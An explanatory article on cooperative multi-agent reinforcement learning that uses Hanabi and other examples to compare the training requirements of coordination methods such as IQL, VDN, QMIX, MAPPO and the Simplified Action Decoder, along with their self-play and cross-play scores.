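# What multi-agent coordination methods assume, and how to compare methods that assume different things

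## Cooperative tasks, self-play and the list of requirements

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is a program that receives observations and picks actions, such as the controller of one of two robots pushing a box, or one player in a card game. Since the reward is shared, no agent gains by misleading another. The agents can still fail badly, because each one sees only part of the situation and has to act without knowing what the others will do.

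Training methods differ in what a developer must supply. One method may need control of every agent during training, while another may need a set of previously trained partners. *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2021) gives a short list of such requirements beside the scores of seven methods. To understand the list, readers need to know how the task is modeled, which game was used, how agents learn, and what the two kinds of score are.

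### The standard model of a cooperative task

Researchers usually describe these tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own action, "partially observable" that no agent need see the whole situation, and "Markov" that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. The definition that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives has these parts:

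- a set of $n$ agents and a set $S$ of states, each state being a full description of the situation, hidden parts included;
- for each agent $i$, a set $A^i$ of actions and a set $\Omega^i$ of observations;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$;
- an observation function $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that the agents then receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$;
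- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which returns one number for the whole team;
- a horizon $H$, the number of steps, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

One observation rarely tells an agent enough, so it keeps a record of everything it has seen and done. This is its action-observation history, $h^i_t = (o^i_0, a^i_0, \dots, a^i_{t-1}, o^i_t)$. A policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and a joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n)$ is one policy per agent. The team wants the joint policy with the highest expected return:

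$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Amato distinguishes the agents from the algorithm that trains them. The algorithm uses the rewards, and during training it may also use information that no agent will see later. Each finished policy takes only its own agent's history as input.

Exact solutions are feasible only for tiny tasks. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations over four steps, each agent can face 15 different observation histories. That gives each agent $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ deterministic policies, and the pair about a billion joint policies. A fifth step raises the number of joint policies to more than $4 \times 10^{18}$. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is complete for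 nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two agents. No polynomial-time algorithm for it can therefore exist, and an exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Exponential time is enough for a single agent with equally limited observations. Practical methods for multiple agents therefore approximate, and extra information during training can improve the approximation.

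### Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four in a larger game.

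On a turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card. This recovers one token, and the player draws a replacement.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

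Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, the team loses its third life, or the deck has run out and every player has taken one last turn. Each card on a stack scores a point, for a maximum of 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Bard and colleagues note that in much of the earlier research such a team kept its points, so two published Hanabi averages do not always use the same scoring rule.

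In Dec-POMDP terms, the state includes every hand and the order of the deck, but an agent's observation leaves out its own cards and the deck. Hints alone cannot close that gap. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players fill in the rest by inferring why a teammate gave a hint. Suppose the red stack is empty and a player points to a teammate's only red card, which is a 1. The teammate has learned only the colour, but can reason that nobody would use a token on a useless card, and so plays it.

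Two agents that practise together can also settle on a far less natural meaning, for example that a red hint means "discard your oldest card". An arbitrary agreement like this about what an action means is called a convention. It works as well as any other as long as both agents follow it.

### How the agents learn

Q-learning is the basis of several methods in the comparison by Nekoei and colleagues. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(h, a)$ of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then always takes the action it rates best. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new history $h'$, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

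$$Q_{\text{new}}(h, a) = Q(h, a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \text{where } \delta = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(h', b) - Q(h, a)$$

Here $b$ runs over the actions open to the agent after $h'$. The error $\delta$ is the difference between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the error to correct. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, if the old estimate was 10, the action earned 1 point and the best estimate afterwards is 12, then the error is 3 and the new estimate is 10.3. Hanabi has far too many histories for a table, so a neural network with a memory produces the estimates instead.

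An agent that always took its greedy action, the one it currently rates best, might never find out that another is better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the greedy one. With ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the greedy action 91 per cent of the time, because a random pick sometimes lands on it too. Developers set $\varepsilon$ to zero after training. In Hanabi, this exploration means that a teammate trying to interpret an action cannot tell whether the agent chose it or drew it at random. The method in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) starts from this problem.

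Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from learned values. The policy is a network with parameters $\psi$ that outputs a probability for each action. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays a game, and for each action it took the algorithm applies the update $\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \gamma^t G\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$, where $G$ is the discounted reward from that step onwards. A larger $G$ raises the probability of that action more. Because $G$ varies a lot from game to game, most versions subtract a baseline from it, typically an estimate of the return the agent could expect from that history. Actor-critic methods learn this estimate alongside the policy and use it to judge each step without waiting for the end of the game. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common example, and independent PPO (IPPO) is the variant in which each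 agent learns separately. These policies sample their actions, so they explore without a separate $\varepsilon$.

### Self-play and cross-play

The common way to train a team is self-play. One learner controls both players and improves both strategies together (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*). Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal strategies are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one training finds, but in a cooperative game it can matter a great deal.

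*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two robots that meet head-on. Each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, but crash if one swerves right and the other left. In self-play training, both robots learn to swerve to the same side, which is picked at random in each run. Robots trained together therefore never crash, but two robots from separate runs crash half the time.

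The two kinds of score put numbers on this difference. The self-play score of a joint policy is its expected return with the partners that trained together, $SP(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = J(\boldsymbol{\pi})$. For the cross-play score of two joint policies $\boldsymbol{\pi}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}_B$ from separate training runs A and B, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, swap partners and average over the two seatings:

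$$XP(\boldsymbol{\pi}_A, \boldsymbol{\pi}_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(\pi^1_B, \pi^2_A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(\pi^1_A, \pi^2_B)$$

The subscript shows which training run an agent comes from, and the superscript shows which seat it takes. With more than two players, the average covers every way of assigning the training runs to the seats.

Suppose a safe pass earns 1 and a crash 0, and four training runs happen to produce two pairs that swerve right and two that swerve left:

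| Robot from | Run 1 (right) | Run 2 (right) | Run 3 (left) | Run 4 (left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (left) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 (left) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A method's average self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, here 1. Its average cross-play score is the mean of the other entries, here 4 out of 12, or one third. Over many runs the cross-play average would approach one half, but with only four runs, one experiment in eight would have all the runs end up on the same side, and the method would look perfect. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also cluster around separate values, and they warn that too few runs can miss some of them.

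Slowing down shows how the self-play and cross-play scores conflict. Suppose it is always safe but takes longer, so two robots that slow down earn 0.8. A method that always teaches robots to slow down then scores 0.8 in both self-play and cross-play. Self-play training doesn't favor slowing down, because swerving earns 1 with the training partner.

The choice of new partners also matters. Within-method cross-play pairs agents from separate runs of the same method, with different random seeds or networks. Between-method cross-play pairs an agent with partners that other methods produced. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a high within-method score necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers. For example, a robot program that breaks every tie in favour of the right would score perfectly with its own copies but crash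 into every robot whose makers preferred the left. Both kinds of test are zero-shot if the new partners have played no practice games together, and few-shot if they have played a limited number.

### Six requirements

Nekoei and colleagues marked each method in their comparison with one or more of six codes:

- C, centralised training: information passes freely between the agents while they learn, although each must later act on its own observations.
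- GA, shared greedy actions: during training, each agent sees the action its teammate rated best as well as the action the teammate actually took.
- L, true card labels: the training algorithm knows which cards an agent really holds and teaches the agent to predict them.
- SYM, symmetries known upfront: somebody tells the algorithm which changes leave the task the same, such as swapping two card colours in Hanabi.
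- P, pretrained partners in sequence: the agent in training, called the learner, practises with a series of finished agents, one after another.
- UP, all partners at once: the learner needs access to all of those finished agents at the same time.

The list covers the methods in one comparison and omits some requirements of other methods. Chirra and colleagues (November 2026) name three restrictive assumptions of existing methods. Known symmetries and populations of training partners are on the list, but access to a simulator that can play out imagined continuations of a game is not. In their approach, a large language model writes the agent's policy as program code and improves it using only self-play results. This requires no known symmetries or training partners, but it does require written rules of the game, a way to run test games, and a model that has already learned a great deal from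 other data.

The word "label" in the third code is ambiguous because the literature uses it in two senses. Nekoei and colleagues use it for the true values of hidden cards, which serve as training targets. Hu, Lerer and colleagues, and Treutlein and colleagues, use it for shared names for actions, observations and states. Two players have such names if both can say "the third lever" and mean the same lever. The two kinds of label are independent. Other-Play, which trains an agent with partners that have swapped such names at random, assumes no shared names, yet Nekoei and colleagues also tested a version of it that learns from the true cards. "Label-free coordination", a term from Treutlein and colleagues, refers only to the absence of shared names, whether or not an algorithm saw the hidden cards. *Hidden-state labels* is a clearer term for the true values, and *action names* for the shared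 names.

### When a requirement binds

The agent needs C, GA, hidden-state labels and SYM only during training. Afterwards, it plays from its own history. How hard these requirements are to meet therefore depends on where training happens. Hu, Lerer and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that several firms build separately and that meet in traffic every day. Each firm can train its own cars together in its own simulator, where it has access to every hidden fact. It cannot do the same with a competitor's cars unless the competitor agrees.

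P and UP also apply during training, but they require someone to prepare the partners beforehand. In one of the main experiments of Nekoei and colleagues, the learner trained with five fixed agents. Four came from value decomposition networks, a centralised training method, and two of the five had used Other-Play, which requires the symmetries. The learner started from an agent pretrained in self-play. So a method listed with only P relied on C and SYM through its partners. Whether this should count against the method depends on where the partners come from. A developer who downloads finished agents, such as those Nekoei and colleagues released, doesn't have to meet the requirements for training them, but must meet them all in a new task that has no agents to download.

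Some requirements apply only when the agent is used, and none of the six codes covers these. Bard and colleagues recommend showing an agent ten games that its new teammates played among themselves before it joins them, which is possible only if such recordings exist. The few-shot tests of Nekoei and colleagues require more, because the learner keeps updating its network while it practises with the new partner, so it needs a partner willing to practise and a reward signal after training is over. In Hanabi, the score provides that signal because everyone can see it, but two cars approaching the same junction have neither practice games nor a score.

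## Centralised training: what agents share while they learn

Nekoei and colleagues use a single code, C, for centralised training, but the term covers very different amounts of sharing. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, knows of no formal definition and counts any use of information or coordination that the agents will no longer have when they act. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training "centralized" if all agents share one Q-network and "decentralized" if each has its own. Hu and Foerster say that independent Q-learning typically takes no advantage of centralised training, yet the independent agents in their Hanabi experiments share a network. Readers therefore need to know exactly what the agents share to tell what a developer has to supply.

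### Weights, experience and control of every player

Agents most commonly share weights, with one network serving every agent. Each agent feeds its own history into its own copy and acts on the output, but every update uses all the agents' experience, so a five-player game yields five players' worth of training data. According to *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this makes better use of data but doesn't specialise the network to each agent's role. Separate networks specialise better, but they need more resources as the number of agents grows and usually take more training. A common compromise, used in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), is to give the shared network the agent's index as an extra input so that it can learn a different behaviour for each agent.

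Agents can also share a pool of experience. Q-learning programs usually keep finished games in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. In Hu and Foerster's independent baseline, each player writes its own record of the game into a common buffer, and the trainer samples these records separately. Their agents with a joint value function store each game as one sample containing every player's record, because the update needs all the records together.

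Both arrangements assume that one developer runs every player, as in self-play. This is also true when the agents share neither weights nor a buffer. Two learners that play millions of games only against each other will still adapt to each other's behaviour.

Many "independent" baselines also share weights. Hu and Foerster's independent Q-learners do, and Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) write in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that their independent PPO method exploits centralised training "solely through sharing network parameters". Comparing such a baseline with a centralised method measures what a joint value or a better-informed critic adds to weight sharing, not the full effect of centralised training. Weight sharing also affects coordination with strangers. An agent that shares its weights with its partner trains with a copy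 of itself, so both players automatically follow any convention the network learns.

### From separate values to a joint value

In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent applies the Q-learning update from the previous section to its own history and action:

$$\delta^i = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q^i(h'^i, b) - Q^i(h^i, a^i)$$

A training step needs only the agent's own history and action and the team's reward. The algorithm treats teammates as part of the environment, which causes trouble because they keep changing as they learn and sometimes act at random. Suppose an agent gives a good hint in Hanabi, and its teammate then explores by playing a random card that loses the team its last life. The loss lowers the agent's estimate of the hint's value. Hu and Foerster point out that the maximum in the formula corrects for the agent's own future exploration but not for the teammate's.

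Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced a method, VDN for short, that learns one value for the whole team as a sum of per-agent values:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^i(h^i, a^i)$$

$$\delta = r + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{b^i} Q^i(h'^i, b^i) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^i(h^i, a^i)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$, two agents rate their chosen actions at 6 and 4, the team earns 1 point, and the agents' highest ratings at the next step are 7 and 5. The error is then $1 + (7 + 5) - (6 + 4) = 3$, and the algorithm uses this one error to correct both agents' estimates. In the Hanabi example, the algorithm can attribute the loss to the teammate's random card because the sum has a separate term for that action.

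The sum also makes the best joint action easy to find, because each term depends on only one agent's action and each agent's best action can be chosen separately. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but finding the best one requires comparing only 50 values. After training, each agent uses only its own term. Training additionally requires all the agents' histories and actions from the same moment of the same game, but not the hidden state.

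QMIX relaxes the sum. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the per-agent values with a mixing network $f_s$ that may be non-linear, provided that the joint value never falls when an agent's value rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(Q^1, \dots, Q^n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q^i} \geq 0 \text{ for every } i$$

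The mixing network's weights are never negative, which guarantees this condition. A second network computes the weights from the true state $s$, so an agent's value can count heavily in one situation and hardly at all in another. But every training step then needs the state as well as every agent's history and action.

The condition rules out some tasks, such as the one in which the two robots must both swerve right or both swerve left. If robot 1 gives right a higher value than left, the mixing network must value "right, left" at least as highly as "left, left", even though only the second avoids a crash. QMIX can learn one of the two conventions, but cannot represent that both work. On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one combat unit and observes only what is near it, Rashid and colleagues nevertheless found that QMIX learned faster and performed better in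 the end than both IQL and VDN.

### A critic with more information than the agents

In actor-critic methods, the critic's only job is to help train the policy, so a developer can give it information that the agent will never have and discard it afterwards. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, use the name MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) for PPO with such a critic, and IPPO for PPO whose critic has only the agent's own view. In the simplest version, both judge an action by its advantage:

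$$A^i = r + \gamma V(x') - V(x)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate of future reward, $x$ is its input before the step and $x'$ its input after it. In IPPO, $x$ is the agent's own history $h^i$. In MAPPO, $x$ contains global information, often combined with the agent's own view. Practical versions average such errors over many steps. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\min\left(\rho^i A^i,\ \text{clip}(\rho^i, 1 - c, 1 + c)\, A^i\right), \qquad \rho^i = \frac{\pi^i_{\text{new}}(a^i \mid h^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{old}}(a^i \mid h^i)}$$

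The clip function limits the ratio $\rho^i$ to the range from $1 - c$ to $1 + c$. With $c = 0.2$, the objective gives no further reward for raising a good action's probability by more than 20 per cent in one round of updates. Limiting updates matters more with several learners than with one, because every agent's update changes its teammates' environment. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the clipping from both the policy and the critic, their independent agents did poorly on all six StarCraft maps they tested.

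| Method | What it learns | What a training step needs |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | one value $Q^i(h^i, a^i)$ per agent | the agent's own history and action, and the reward |
| VDN | a sum of per-agent values | all agents' histories and actions from the same moment, and the reward |
| QMIX | a monotonic mix of per-agent values | the same as VDN, plus the state |
| IPPO | a policy and a critic $V(h^i)$ | the agent's own history and action, and the reward |
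| MAPPO | a policy and a critic with global input | the same as IPPO, plus the global input |

In Yu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, the critic also receives the agent's own hand. This is hidden information, like the hidden-state labels of code L, but the agent never learns to predict it directly.

### What the sharing buys in Hanabi

Hu and Foerster trained IQL and VDN 13 times for each number of players and tested each agent in 100,000 games. Yu and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO at least three times each. All four methods share weights. The table gives their mean self-play scores.

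| Players | IQL | VDN | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.83 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.71 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 21.99 | 23.03 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.60 | 21.18 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

With two players, centralised values and critics make little difference. VDN's lead of 0.06 over IQL is about the size of its standard error, and IPPO is slightly ahead of MAPPO. With four players, VDN leads IQL by 1.04 points and reaches a perfect score in 24 per cent of games, compared with 10 per cent for IQL. With five, VDN's mean is 0.58 higher, but both methods reach a perfect score in only about 2.3 per cent of games. Hu and Foerster report that scores with three or more players were still rising after 72 hours of training, so part of the gap may come from faster learning and might shrink with more time.

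MAPPO's lead over IPPO grows steadily, from 0.52 with three players to 2.29 with five. The two differ only in whether the critic's input includes the agent's own cards, so those cards must account for the gap, apart from chance. This may be because every teammate sees the cards and acts on them. A critic without the cards lacks information that explains the teammates' behaviour, and a larger team produces more of that behaviour.

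### When a centralised critic helps

In StarCraft, IPPO at first looked far better than MAPPO on two hard maps, when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared their own IPPO results with MAPPO results from concurrent work. IPPO won 80 per cent of games against MAPPO's 0 on one map, and 60 per cent against 9 on the other. Yu and colleagues later measured win rates of 98 per cent for IPPO and 100 for MAPPO on the first map, and 84 and 88 on the second. Across all the maps they tested, the two methods performed about equally well.

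Yu and colleagues found that the critic's input strongly affects performance. Joining all the agents' observations into one long input worked badly, particularly in large teams. The game's own global state worked better but left out details such as which actions a unit could take. Combining the global state with the local view worked best. Two critics with the same code C can therefore perform very differently. In their football tests, these inputs don't differ because every agent already observes the full state.

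The theory gives less reason to expect a benefit than the usual intuition does. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider critics that have become accurate. They prove that a critic with all the agents' histories gives each policy the same update on average as a critic with only that agent's history. The proof rests on this relation:

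$$Q^i(h^i, a^i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h^i, a^i\,\right]$$

The separate critic's estimates already average over everything the teammates might have seen and done. The centralised critic estimates a separate value for each of those cases, but the agent's policy does not have the information to distinguish them, so its updates average over them anyway.

A small game called the Climb Game shows the consequence. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time and receive a shared reward:

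| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents begin by choosing at random, agent 1's expected reward is $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 \approx -6.3$ from A, about −7.7 from B and about 3.7 from C. C is also the best choice for agent 2. A centralised critic can learn that "A, A" is worth 11, but agent 1 still chooses without knowing what agent 2 will do, so the average update pushes it towards C. In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that both kinds of critic led the agents to "C, C", worth 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found "A, A".

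*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a centralised critic's updates vary at least as much as a separate critic's. In its breakfast example, cereal with milk earns 3 and cereal with vodka earns 0. If a teammate picks the drink at random, a separate critic rates cereal at 1.5 every time. A centralised critic rates it at 3 or 0 depending on the drink, so its ratings have the same average but are noisier.

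A critic that receives the current state but not the agents' histories can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agents can listen before they open one. Listening doesn't change the tiger's position, so the critic assigns the same value whether or not they have listened, and the agents get too little credit for gathering information. Giving the critic both the state and the histories removes this bias.

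These proofs assume accurate critics, but in practice a critic has to learn its values while the policies keep changing. A centralised critic often learns more easily, which can outweigh the extra noise. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, critics with all the histories and separate critics performed the same on most tasks. Separate critics were more reliable in some navigation tasks and in the tiger game, where agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened a door they had settled on. Critics with both state and histories usually did best on the more complicated tasks, and the researchers recommend them when little is known about a task.

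The Hanabi gains are compatible with this theory. Easier learning is one explanation, and the way MAPPO uses the critic may be another. The variance proof concerns updates that use the critic's estimate in place of the reward that followed, whereas MAPPO uses the critic largely as a baseline, subtracting the reward the team could have expected anyway. If an agent holds a poor hand, the team will probably score low whatever it does, and a critic that receives the hand as input can account for this.

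### Learning joint actions on a grid

Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, tested a stronger kind of sharing. Two predators chased two prey on a grid, and each team used either IQL or central Q-learning, which keeps one table of values for all 25 joint actions of a team's two members. They varied the agents' speed and stamina in six settings, on a 5×5 and an 8×8 grid, and tried all four pairings of the two methods. Each condition had ten runs of 200,000 games. The learners used tables instead of neural networks, so approximation errors could not affect the comparison.

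Central Q-learning did worse than IQL in both roles. IQL was significantly better in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. Predators with a joint table took up to 18.2 steps longer to capture their prey than independent ones. They also coordinated no more by the study's measures, which included how well they hunted with a random partner and how often the two predators flanked their prey.

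This is partly because each agent averaged the joint values over all the actions its partner might take, which discards much of what a joint table adds, as in the Climb Game. In a variant, both predators instead did their parts of the best joint action. This cut the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7 on the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, but made the predators 6 to 15 per cent slower in every setting on the large grid. In 80 to 94 per cent of the situations they met on the large grid, the team had never tried the joint action with the highest value in its table. A joint table is only useful where the team has tried enough of the joint actions, and the number of joint actions multiplies with every extra agent.

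The study also shows that the way methods break ties between actions can change which one does better. In the usual code, IQL takes the first action on the list when several have equal value, while central Q-learning picks one of them at random. In self-play on the large grid, IQL had shorter games in five of six settings with the usual code, but central Q-learning did in five of six once both picked at random. The results are limited because one predator can catch prey alone, so the task never requires teamwork. They also may not carry over to neural networks or larger teams.

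Other recent comparisons are just as mixed. In a board game that combines cooperation and competition, *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) found that MAPPO learned faster and earned more than independent learners. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a final reward of 1.92 for MAPPO and −23.19 for IPPO in a task where agents must cover landmarks. However, landmark coverage was 0.960 for IPPO and 0.273 for MAPPO, so it is unclear which team did the task better. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compares nine methods on several measures and finds no overall winner. MAPPO was often among the best on reward but did not always have the fewest conflicts between agents or the least idle time.

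### One owner or several

Centralised training is usually easy to arrange when one developer owns every agent, as a car maker does in its own simulator. The same is true of many teams of language-model agents. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025), a critic receives the complete transcript and all tool logs during training, and at run time each agent works from a short extract. The remaining difficulty is mostly computation. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of the power sector, notes that separate critics don't get larger as agents are added, which favours IPPO when observations are large.

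Even a single owner may have no simulator. Amato notes that decentralised training is the only option if robots must learn on the job without a central training phase. Lyu and colleagues recommend separate critics as the default wherever central training is difficult or impossible.

When agents have different owners, it matters what a method requires them to share. The VDN formula needs only two numbers from each teammate per step, the value of the action it took and the value of its best next action. Two car makers could in principle train this way in a joint simulator without revealing their networks or sensor data. Weight sharing would require them to install the same network, and QMIX and MAPPO would also need the state or other global information.

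If the other firm refuses, or the partner is a human driver whose observations and values no trainer can read, developers usually train with copies of their own agent instead. This formally satisfies C, but the real partner shared nothing during training, so the conventions learned with the copies may fail with that partner. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) notes this risk for humans too.

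## Shared greedy actions: separating a teammate's signal from its exploration

The shared greedy actions requirement (code GA) is a small addition to centralised training. Hu and Foerster introduced it in the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), and Nekoei and colleagues list it for all four versions of SAD in their comparison.

Sharing greedy actions matters most where agents communicate through ordinary moves. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Foerster, Song and colleagues estimated that their Hanabi agents conveyed about 40 per cent of the information about hidden cards through conventions. The rest came from counting cards and from the literal meaning of hints. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that signals sent through moves are often ambiguous, because teammates have to tell a deliberate signal from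 an ordinary move.

Exploration makes an agent's signals harder to interpret, because its teammates can't tell a random move from a chosen one. One solution is to explore less. According to Hu and Foerster, Bard and colleagues did this with one of their Hanabi agents, setting $\varepsilon$ to zero after a short initial phase. However, an agent trained this way soon stops looking for better strategies.

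### How exploration blurs a belief

Suppose agent $i$ wants to work out what a move by teammate $j$ reveals. Let $\tau$ be one possible account of the whole game so far, hidden cards included, and let $B(\tau)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives this account before the move. After seeing action $a$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\tau \mid a) = \frac{\pi^j(a \mid h^j(\tau))\, B(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \pi^j(a \mid h^j(\tau'))\, B(\tau')}$$

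where $h^j(\tau)$ is the history the teammate would have if $\tau$ were true. An account becomes more probable if it makes the teammate's move more likely than the other accounts do.

Now let $g(\tau)$ be the teammate's greedy action under account $\tau$, and $m$ the number of possible actions. A teammate that explores with probability $\varepsilon$ follows the policy

$$\pi^j(a \mid h^j(\tau)) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[g(\tau) = a] + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

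where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first term picks out the accounts under which the teammate would have preferred $a$. The second term is the same for every account, so it carries no information. Putting the policy into Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\tau \mid a) = \frac{\left((1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[g(\tau) = a] + \varepsilon/m\right) B(\tau)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,C + \varepsilon/m}$$

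where $C$ is the total probability, before the move, of all accounts with $g(\tau) = a$. Because of the $\varepsilon/m$ in the numerator, accounts under which the teammate would never have preferred $a$ keep some of their probability. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the agent learns nothing from the move and its belief stays where it was.

If agent $i$ sees the greedy action itself, every term with $\varepsilon$ disappears:

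$$P(\tau \mid g = a) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[g(\tau) = a]\, B(\tau)}{C}$$

For an example, take two-player Hanabi, which has 20 actions: five plays, five discards and ten hints. The teammate discards its newest card. Agent $i$ doesn't know its own hand, but the teammate does, and suppose that only 10 per cent of the hands agent $i$ might hold would have made the teammate prefer this discard. The probability that agent $i$ holds one of these hands then rises to

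$$\frac{C\,(1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/m)}{C\,(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/m}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is $0.0905 / 0.095$, or about 95 per cent. The table also shows a case where only 1 per cent of hands would have led to the discard.

| What agent $i$ sees | 10% of hands fit | 1% of hands fit |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy action | 100% | 100% |
| Executed action, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 95.3% | 64.6% |
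| Executed action, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Executed action, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Exploration obscures specific signals the most. If the teammate would deliberately choose a move for only one hand in a hundred, agent $i$ should learn a lot from seeing it. But the rarer the reason for a move, the more likely it is that the teammate chose it at random.

The amount of blurring depends on the exploration rate. In their Hanabi experiments, Hu and Foerster ran 80 parallel threads of games, with $\varepsilon$ ranging from 0.1 to $10^{-8}$ across threads. The average $\varepsilon$ was about 0.007, so the blurring was much milder in most games than in the table, though it was worst in the threads where the agents explored most.

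### Two actions per turn

A SAD agent in effect takes two actions on each turn during training:

1. The agent computes its value estimate for every action and notes the greedy one.
2. It picks the action to execute, which is the greedy one with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and otherwise a random draw.
3. The game carries out only the executed action.
4. At the next step, the teammates observe the executed action as usual and receive the greedy action as an extra input.
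5. The trainer stores the game, with both kinds of action, and uses it to update the network.
6. After training, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the two actions are always the same, so each agent fills the extra input with the action it has just observed.

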